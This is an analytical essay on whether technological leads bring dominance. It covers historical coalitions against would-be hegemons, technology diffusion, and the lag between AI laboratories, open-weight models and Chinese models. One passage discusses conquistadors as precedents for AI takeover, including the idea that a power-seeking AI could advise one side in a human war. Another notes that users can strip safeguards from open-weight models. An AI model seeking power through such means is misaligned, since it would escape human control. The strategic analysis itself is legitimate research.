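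Opposition to Assyria continued, but in separate places and seldom at the same time, so Assyria could usually deal with one front before turning to another. Urartu, a kingdom in the mountains to the north, backed the states of northern Syria and lost in 743. A few years later, Damascus and Israel tried to force Judah into a common front. Judah's king sent Assyria a gift and asked it to attack them, and Damascus fell in 732. Elam, in south-western Iran, supported revolts in Babylonia, while Egypt encouraged rebels on the Mediterranean coast.

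Assyria never held Babylonia securely. Assyrian kings tried ruling it directly and through clients, and in 689 BCE one of them destroyed the city of Babylon, but the region kept revolting. In the 610s, after disputes over the throne had weakened Assyria, the Babylonians allied with the Medes, a people from beyond the empire's eastern border, and together they sacked the Assyrian capital. This successful coalition came more than a century after the one that might have prevented Assyrian dominance.

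### Persia's failure in Greece

The Greek coalition that defeated Persia was small and divided. When Xerxes invaded in 480 BCE, only about thirty Greek states resisted him to the end. Thebes and most of Thessaly sided with him, and Argos stayed out. The allies argued over who should command the fleet. Judging by the Chinese alliances, we might have expected this one to fail.

The sea helped the Greeks balance against Persia. Kaufman and colleagues report Richard Little's finding, in his chapter, that the Aegean and the Hellespont, the strait between Asia and Europe, were an important barrier to Persian expansion into Greece. Xerxes's large army depended on ships for supplies and for protection along the coast. After the Greeks defeated his fleet at Salamis, he took much of the army home, and the Greeks beat the rest at Plataea the next year.

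Geography alone does not explain the difference very well. The Romans made the whole Mediterranean a supply route, and city-states lasted as well on the plains of Mesopotamia as in mountainous Greece. Water can block an army or supply it, depending on who controls the ships. Local loyalties probably mattered too. People attached to their own city or nation resist foreign rule more fiercely, so a conqueror has to spend more to keep control of them.

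Despite the barrier that had stopped its conquest of Greece, Persia was able to gain influence there with money. It helped Sparta build the fleet that defeated Athens in 404 BC, then financed Sparta's enemies, and in 386 BC it dictated the terms of a general peace among the Greeks.

### Europe after 1495

The usual explanation for Europe's survival as a system of many states is that coalitions stopped each would-be hegemon. Hui thinks the would-be hegemons were also bad at dominating. France and the Habsburgs, the main rivals of the sixteenth century, fought with mercenaries, whom they paid by borrowing and selling offices. Lenders demanded control of future taxes as security. When the money ran out, as it often did, the soldiers mutinied. Neither side could decisively defeat the other, and Hui calls the result a "balance of relative weaknesses".

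Prussia and Russia later built stronger administrations and used them to expand. Revolutionary France went much further, introducing direct rule, universal conscription and a national tax system, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to repeating Qin's success. Hui gives several reasons why he failed. French methods were so new that they alarmed everyone, whereas Qin's had looked like an improvement on what its neighbours already did. Many of the countries he conquered had no strong central administration for him to take over. Britain could also borrow cheaply from the public and pay his allies to desert him.

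Napoleon also depended heavily on those allies, who supplied about half of the 600,000 men he assembled against Russia in 1812. Qin raised the same number against Chu in the 220s BCE from its own subjects, although France may well have had more people (about 25 million) than all the Chinese states together (about 20 million). Because Napoleon might later need a defeated enemy as an ally, he could not destroy its army as Qin had. Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies and turned on him.

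Other scholars dispute parts of this account. John Vasquez argues that overexpansion, not balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule an entire system must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so success depends on attacking them in a workable order. Another objection is that mountains and seas protected European states better than Chinese ones. Hui replies that mountain ranges and great rivers also separated the Chinese states. This seems incomplete, because no Chinese state had a barrier like the English Channel, which protected Britain, the state that kept paying for new coalitions. Because the comparison covers only two systems with many differences between them, it can show that these causes were at work but not how much each contributed.

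Outside powers such as Russia also helped maintain Europe's balance, as the historian Ludwig Dehio argued. Kaufman and colleagues think conquest can bring in such powers, because it gives peoples on an empire's new borders a reason to form their own states and armies. These new powers may preserve the balance or replace the old hegemon, as Rome did in the Greek world.

### Why states resist armies more than navies

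Jack Levy does not think balance-of-power theory applies everywhere. He and William Thompson tested it on five centuries of European history, first in a 2005 study and then in work that separated land powers from sea powers. If concentrated power in itself provokes resistance, coalitions against the leading state should become more common as its share of power grows, whether that power is in armies or fleets.

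Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. A state could therefore be the strongest land power on the continent for a long time without facing a coalition.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated, the opposite of the pattern on land. Alliances with the leader were also more frequent and larger than those against it.

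Levy and Thompson argue that states fear large armies more than large navies because an army can cross a border, seize land and replace a government, while a navy mostly cannot. In 1915 the writer Norman Angell asked why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism". Levy and Thompson add that the leading sea power has usually been the leading economy too, and wants access to markets more than territory in other great powers' homelands. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they gain from its protection and commerce. This would explain why no great coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

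The naval result warrants caution because only a few states have led at sea, among them the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States. These states also shared other features, such as small peacetime armies for much of their history, so it is hard to tell which feature reassured the other great powers. Weaker peoples overseas had little reason to feel reassured, as Britain's conquests in India show. Levy and Thompson themselves think that the European and global arrangements of the last five centuries are "probably not generalizable to other systems".

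### What to check in a new case

These cases suggest the following questions about any state that might come to dominate its system.

1. Do its possible opponents still outweigh it when we add their strength together, and how long will that remain true?
2. Does it threaten their territory and governments, or mainly compete with them for trade and influence?
3. Do they agree that it is the main danger, or do some of them fear a neighbour more?
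4. Is any single opponent strong enough, and close enough, that its own effort would change the outcome?
5. Can opponents act under one command and keep the alliance together when a ruler dies or loses interest?
6. What can the rising state offer to individual governments, or to officials inside them, to stay out or change sides?
7. Can opponents copy its methods in time, and who at home would lose power or income if they did?
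8. Does each gain add more to its strength than it costs to hold, given its administration and the resistance of the people it rules?
9. How much does it rely on allies who could desert it?
10. Do distance, water or other barriers limit its reach with the technology of the time?
11. Are there powers outside the contest that could still enter it, and would they restore a balance or take the leader's place?

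## How fast did earlier technologies spread, and did the leaders gain dominance?

How quickly opponents can copy a rising state's methods depends partly on how fast technology spreads. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated when each of 15 technologies, including ships, tractors and telephones, reached each of 166 countries over two centuries. On average a technology arrived 47 years after its invention, and the median lag was 35 years. The journal version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45 years.

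### How economists date a technology's arrival

Few countries recorded the year in which they first used a steamship or a telephone, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how use grew later. In simplified form, their model is:

log of use in year t = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The last term rises fast at first and then flattens. If c is 1, it grows by about 0.2 per year when the technology has been in use for five years, but by only 0.02 per year after fifty. Steep growth in use therefore suggests that a country adopted the technology recently.

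Comin and Hobijn estimate that merchant steam and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lag from the first American steamboat patent, in 1788, was 113 years for Japan and 171 for Nigeria. The 1901 estimate reflects the growth of Japan's whole merchant fleet. A government that needs only a few ships can have them decades earlier, and Japan already had a few steam warships in the 1850s. The method also fails where records start long after a technology arrived, because the adoption curve is already flat. Comin and Hobijn obtained plausible and precise dates for 65 percent of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data.

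Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the approach to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They also estimated, adjusting for income, how heavily each country used a technology once it had arrived, which the constant a in the formula reflects. The table gives some of their results, with their logarithmic averages for use converted into percentages.

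| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years | Use in the average country, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Over the past two centuries, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shrunk everywhere, and faster outside the West than within it. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, a trend that began long before computers. Over the same period, poor countries have fallen further short of Western levels of use. Comin and Mestieri estimate that these two trends account for about three quarters of the growth in the income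 gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

The gap in use may have started to close for the newest technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, adds mobile networks and green energy to the data. It reports an average lag of only two years for 4G networks, and higher use of 4G in developing countries than in advanced ones. But its figures for mobile networks count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they are weaker evidence of use than they seem. Recent technologies also have short lags partly because they are recent. 4G launched in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so its recorded lag could not be as long as the 56-year average for solar power, which dates from 1954.

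These worldwide averages overstate how long a leader can expect to stay ahead of its strongest rivals, because they include many countries that were never serious rivals. Japan was slow to adopt steamships, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies faster than the average for the rich countries of the OECD. Its income per head rose from 58 percent below the OECD average in 1870 to 26 percent above it in 1980. Such reversals are unusual. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, and that their levels of use converge by about 4 percent a year within a typical technology, which would halve a gap in about 17 years.

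### Why some technologies are harder to copy

Political scientist Michael Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory" holds that the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much money and organisational change it takes to adopt (*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz 2018). An innovation costs less to adopt if it uses commercial technology. It requires more organisational change if it alters what a force sees as its main task or threatens the standing of its senior officers. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best battleship navy and at first wanted carriers mainly to scout for battleships. Japan and the United States turned them into floating airfields and changed naval warfare.

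Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the 2010 book that set out Horowitz's theory, describes how the theory applies to other cases. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, so states acquired them as the cost came down. Suicide bombing is cheap, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it because it would have upset how they worked. The theory also explains how a leader can lose ground through its own invention. Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 made every older battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Germany had fewer old ships to replace and could start again on more equal terms.

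Andrea and Mauro Gilli put more weight on technical difficulty. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares Germany's response to the *Dreadnought* with China's attempts to match American fighter jets. Germany had a comparable battleship in service within three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 only in about 2017. They argue that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they give the example that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine jet. Much of the necessary skill is also tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, they cite former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who argue that knowledge of this kind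 is hard to steal.

*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) replies that complexity only partly explains why weapons spread slowly. Governments also slow the spread with export controls, patent law and treaties, and anti-proliferation treaties exist because technical barriers alone are not high enough. States can buy weapons that they can't make. China has also made progress since 2019. It now builds J-20s in large numbers with its own engines, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft designs, so its lag in fighters may be shrinking.

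In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain economic power over several decades by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or machine tools, through many industries, and that inventing them first matters much less. To spread them, a country needs many ordinary engineers and technicians. Late nineteenth-century Germany led the world in chemical research, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, mechanised more of its economy and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan overtook American firms in memory chips and consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy than through Japan's.

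These accounts conflict in places. Horowitz expects an innovation to spread quickly when the underlying technology is commercial. If civilian firms keep leading in AI, he argues, armies everywhere could soon have similar tools, but military research that others can't draw on would give the first adopters a larger advantage. Gilli and Gilli would reply that a rival with all the parts still has to make them work together. China's fighter jets support this, since China had the money and the will to build good ones and still took more than a decade. But their argument can't explain why militant groups ignored a tactic as simple as suicide bombing. Ding's view is harder to compare with the others because he explains a different outcome. A superior weapon could win a war long before the wider economy made any difference, but the economy may matter more over fifty years.

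### British machinery and the export bans

British governments tried for more than a century to keep industrial skills at home. From 1719 it was a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and from 1774 Parliament banned the export of textile tools, and later of machines and plans.

Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. Within about twelve years, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had opened a mill near Düsseldorf, which he also named Cromford, using technology that an associate had obtained in England. The American merchant Moses Brown had acquired spinning machines modelled on British ones, but his workers could not get them to run properly. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, ignored Britain's ban on skilled textile workers emigrating and sailed to America. He rebuilt Brown's machines, and by the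 end of 1790 they were spinning cotton in Rhode Island.

Britain was about 12 years ahead of Germany and 19 years ahead of the United States, if we count from one working mill to the next. Slater's success supports what Gilli and Gilli say about tacit skill, since Brown had the machines but needed someone who knew how to run them. It also shows that tacit skill gives a leader limited protection, because skilled people can emigrate. The bans may have delayed some of Britain's competitors, but we can't tell by how much without knowing how fast the machines would have spread without them. Parliament let artisans leave freely in 1824 and dropped the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. By then, American, French and Belgian firms were building their own machines.

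Most of the world took much longer to adopt the technology. In Comin and Mestieri's sample of 23 countries, the average adoption lag for spindles was 130 years. British industry therefore had a short lead over its nearest competitors and a very long one over most other countries.

Britain's lead over nearby competitors brought it wealth and a growing share of world output, but no control over France, Prussia or the United States. The industrial countries gained much more where their lead was long. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) reports that Europe and India each had about a quarter of world manufacturing in 1790 and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent, and by 1914 Europeans controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Machinery can't explain all of this expansion, since Europeans already controlled roughly a third of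 the land in 1800 and the East India Company had conquered Bengal before Arkwright built his mill. But machinery did make conquest easier. In the First Opium War, British steamships could tow warships up Chinese rivers against wind and current.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American leaders had expected a longer monopoly. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

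The basic science behind the atomic bomb was never secret for long. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts how several physicists independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of learning about nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, in early 1939. A French team published the key measurement that April. Building a bomb was much harder than understanding one, and at its peak the American project employed one in every thousand Americans. After the explosions over Japan, every government knew that such an effort would succeed.

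Historians often estimate that espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. A shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet scientists more than a lack of knowledge did. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. But the Soviet army seized uranium in Germany, which, according to Ord, brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, and low-grade ore was too common for anyone to control for long.

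The American atomic stockpile grew slowly. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948, none of them assembled. A team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

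The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from backing the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or blockading West Berlin that June. Winston Churchill believed that only the bomb had kept Soviet forces out of Western Europe. Even if he was right, the monopoly protected American allies but did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, thought that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and would be far worse once both sides had nuclear weapons. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he reportedly said, though the magazine *Life* dated the remark to 1950, after the first Soviet test. His argument depends on how likely the later war was. Suppose, to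 use invented figures, that a preventive war would have killed 5 million people and a later nuclear war 100 million. Attacking first would then have saved lives on average only if the chance of the later war was above 5 percent, and it would have made 5 million deaths certain to avoid a risk. His argument also assumes that the first attack would have ended the danger, which the Harmon committee doubted.

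People still disagree about whether the United States could have won. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argues that the United States could have achieved world domination by attacking in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The stockpile figures support the reply for at least the first three years. By 1949 the United States had many more bombs, but its monopoly was nearly over.

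### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The Iberian conquests are the best-known cases in which a few people with better technology came to rule many. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa and Malacca for Portugal in 1510 and 1511, each with 1,000 to 2,000 men.

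In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo points out that the three conquerors commanded a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked and often fought among themselves. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so, since this was long before the industrial revolution. He concludes that a modest lead in technology, combined with skilful diplomacy and strategy, can sometimes be enough to take over a large region quickly.

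In Mexico and Peru, the invaders had other advantages. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor and much of the population. Cortés also received several hundred Spanish reinforcements, and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought for him at the final siege. His main ally was Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, and the losing side had good reason to help Pizarro.

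Disease can't fully explain these conquests. Cortés had entered the Aztec capital and taken the emperor Moctezuma hostage before smallpox arrived, although the Aztecs later drove him out with heavy losses. Kokotajlo includes Albuquerque partly because the peoples of the Indian Ocean already lived with the same diseases as Europeans. He replied to the point about allies in the discussion under Katja Grace's post, saying that an AI seeking power would use them too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. This is a fair point about method, since the Tlaxcalans fought for their own reasons but the Spanish ended up ruling Mexico. However, the Spanish victory also required a large army of local people who hated the Aztecs, so we can't credit it to Spanish technology alone.

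Failed expeditions seem to me a more serious objection for anyone who wants a base rate. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived to reach Mexico. Ming warships defeated the Portuguese off southern China in 1521, and Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. In Chile the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback within a few decades, drove the Spanish from most of their territory after 1598 and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo's three cases show that such conquests are possible, but to estimate how often they succeed, we would have to count all the attempts.

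The conquests also gave Spain more control than Portugal. Spain replaced the Aztec and Inca governments, though an Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. The Portuguese held ports and made merchants buy passes to trade by sea, but they ruled little inland territory. Many of their opponents already had cannon. Portugal led in warships and gunnery in the Indian Ocean for about a century, until the Dutch and English arrived with strong fleets. Portugal never controlled the foreign policy of the large Asian states.

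### How often does technology jump ahead?

A leader might also gain its advantage suddenly, before anyone has time to respond. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty measures, such as the size of ships or the range of guns. The researchers extended the past trend for each measure and worked out how many years of ordinary progress each new record represented. If bridge spans had been growing by one metre a year, for example, a new bridge 150 metres longer than the last record would represent a jump of about 150 years.

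They found ten clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Among them were an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and a high-temperature superconductor. They also listed 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The largest jump overall was the atomic bomb, which released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that it equaled about 7,000 years of progress. It was not clearly cheaper for the energy it released, which helps explain why the United States had so few at first.

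These figures can't serve directly as a base rate for sudden leads between rivals. The researchers partly looked for likely jumps, so their sample probably overstates how common jumps are. Most of the ten jumps also gave nobody power over anyone else. One was a long bridge, for example, and another was the *Great Eastern*, which lost money as a passenger ship.

Three of the ten were weapons: the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile and the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from about 120 kilometres away in 1918. None brought its first owner lasting hegemony. Germany lost the war within months of first using the Paris Gun. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the United States flew one over its full range in November 1958. Three cases are too few to show much about the true rate. Even if 60 percent of such weapons brought hegemony, three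 failures in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time.

The search would also have missed Cortés's advantage. Europeans had fought with steel swords and horses for centuries, and neither was a break in any trend. They gave him a sudden lead only because he used them against people who had never faced them.

### Did longer leads bring dominance?

In these cases, the length of a lead was only a rough guide to whether the leader gained dominance. Leads of four years for the atomic bomb and 12 to 19 years for cotton mills did not give the leaders control over their closest rivals. Conquest was more common where the lead was much longer. The peoples of Mexico and Peru had no iron weapons, which the Near East had used for more than 2,500 years, and many of the countries that Europeans colonised in the nineteenth century were generations behind in industry.

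But a large gap did not always lead to conquest. Japan was far behind when American steam warships arrived in 1853, but no foreign power colonised it. After 1868, its new government imported machinery and hired foreign experts, and within forty years Japan had defeated Russia in war. The Mapuche had no comparable state or industry, but they learned quickly enough to defend their land. Both had enough time after first contact to copy what they needed before they could be defeated.

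How quickly the leader could use its advantage probably mattered more than how many years its lead lasted. Cortés needed about two years to destroy the Aztec state, far less than its people would have needed to breed horses and forge steel. The United States had a more powerful weapon but could not build and deliver enough bombs to defeat the Soviet Union before the Soviet Union had its own. Whether a lead could be decisive therefore depends on whether the leader can turn its technology into control before its opponents can copy the technology or find a defence against it. The time each side needs can change during the contest, as when Fuchs's information shortened the Soviet project.

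## How fast do advanced AI capabilities spread?

AI laboratories usually match one another's best models within months, whereas it took 19 years for a British kind of cotton mill to run in the United States. Businesses have been much slower to put the models to profitable use. People who talk about "the AI lead" may mean any of four gaps:

- the gap between the leading laboratory and the next one
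- the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models
- the gap between American and Chinese models
- the time between the first appearance of a capability and its ordinary use.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable computers can run, copy or alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a service the developer controls.

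### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a lead of 7 points corresponds to roughly six months of progress.

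A more direct method is to take the follower's best model and measure how long it has been since the leader had nothing better. This lag depends on the date of measurement. Suppose a follower's new model equals what the leader had four months earlier, and the follower releases nothing else for six months while the leader keeps improving. The lag is four months on the day of release and nearly ten just before the next release, an average of seven. Some researchers report the lag at release and others report the average over many days, so their figures can differ even if they agree on how capable each model is.

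### The leading laboratories

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The longest stay since then was a little over three months, by OpenAI's o1. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

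Those counts are by model, so they include cases where a company overtakes itself, as OpenAI did in April 2026 when GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro at the top. The gap between companies is a better guide to how long one of them stays ahead. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's best model had 159.4 points and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6. At 14 points a year, that difference equals a little over two months of progress. Google's model had led until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, twelve weeks before Epoch's analysis ended, so the gap measured by dates is nearly three months. The margins of error of the two scores overlap heavily, so it is uncertain which model is ahead.

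In June, a different index, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), showed a clearer leader, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other laboratory's best model. The best score by a closed model on that index had risen about 9 points in the previous three months, so at that pace Anthropic was less than two months ahead. A week after the model's launch, Artificial Analysis listed it as unavailable.

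### Open-weight models

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples.

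That test is generous. If the open model must have the higher central estimate, the average lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, and gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months at the recent pace. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150), which was eight months older, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older, though the generous test might count Kimi as level with Gemini.

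Others have found both shorter and longer lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. But developers of open models may tune them to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often keep their questions secret by using open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

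Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, looked only at cyber skills. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

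AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But I would give them more weight than the short tasks when forecasting what an attacker could do alone, since an attacker has to complete a whole sequence of steps. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, agrees with the longer figure. It put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed models.

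### The United States and China

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so most studies of the open-closed and US-China gaps compare the same models. The gaps would still differ if an American company published the weights of the world's best model. A Chinese ministry could run it the same day, but Chinese laboratories would not yet be able to build one like it.

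Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. It treated scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had seen. CAISI (2026) put it about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is:

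p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

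DeepSeek's own report implies a lag of only about two months. Part of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of hard science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90 percent. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 78 and 44 percent, and on its hacking test they were 71 and 32 percent. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy, although it is hardly neutral between the United States and China.

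In July, how Moonshot's Kimi K3 compared with the leading models depended heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, in a comparison by the evaluator Arena. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found its cyber skills "significantly below" those of the newest frontier models. One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

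Later estimates differ on whether China's lag is shrinking. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote in October that the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a collection of reasoning and language tasks, down from 9 percent in May. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 and 83.4. This gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast LiveBench scores rise, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the Artificial Analysis index had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, though Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do poorly. The article projects that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

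The evidence best supports Chinese models lagging American ones by about six to eight months, with a shorter lag for website code and a longer one for demanding, multi-step work. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, notes that Chinese models have kept trailing in evaluations while American commentators keep describing China as catching up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that these commentators often mistake China's ambitions or resources for useful capabilities.

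### How capabilities reach other laboratories

Much of the knowledge spreads openly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and could bring unwritten skills with them, as Samuel Slater did when he moved to Rhode Island. A product launch can help competitors by showing them that an approach works, even when its maker explains nothing. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly showed other governments that an atomic bomb was possible.

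A laboratory can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The answers are most useful when they include the rival model's step-by-step reasoning. Distillation can save the follower a lot of work, but it requires access to the rival's model and mainly teaches skills that appear in the collected answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well in general rankings but badly on hard exploits. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

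Stealing a model would save even more time, because the weights are computer files and a thief who copied them would have the finished model. Gilli and Gilli's argument that complex weapons are hard to copy applies poorly here, since the thief wouldn't have to rebuild anything. The thief would still need powerful computers to run the model and skilled staff to make the next one. Thieves can also take designs. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

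When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get the finished model without stealing it. The developer can't recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI had almost no difficulty getting the open models it tested to do its tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

### What slows the spread

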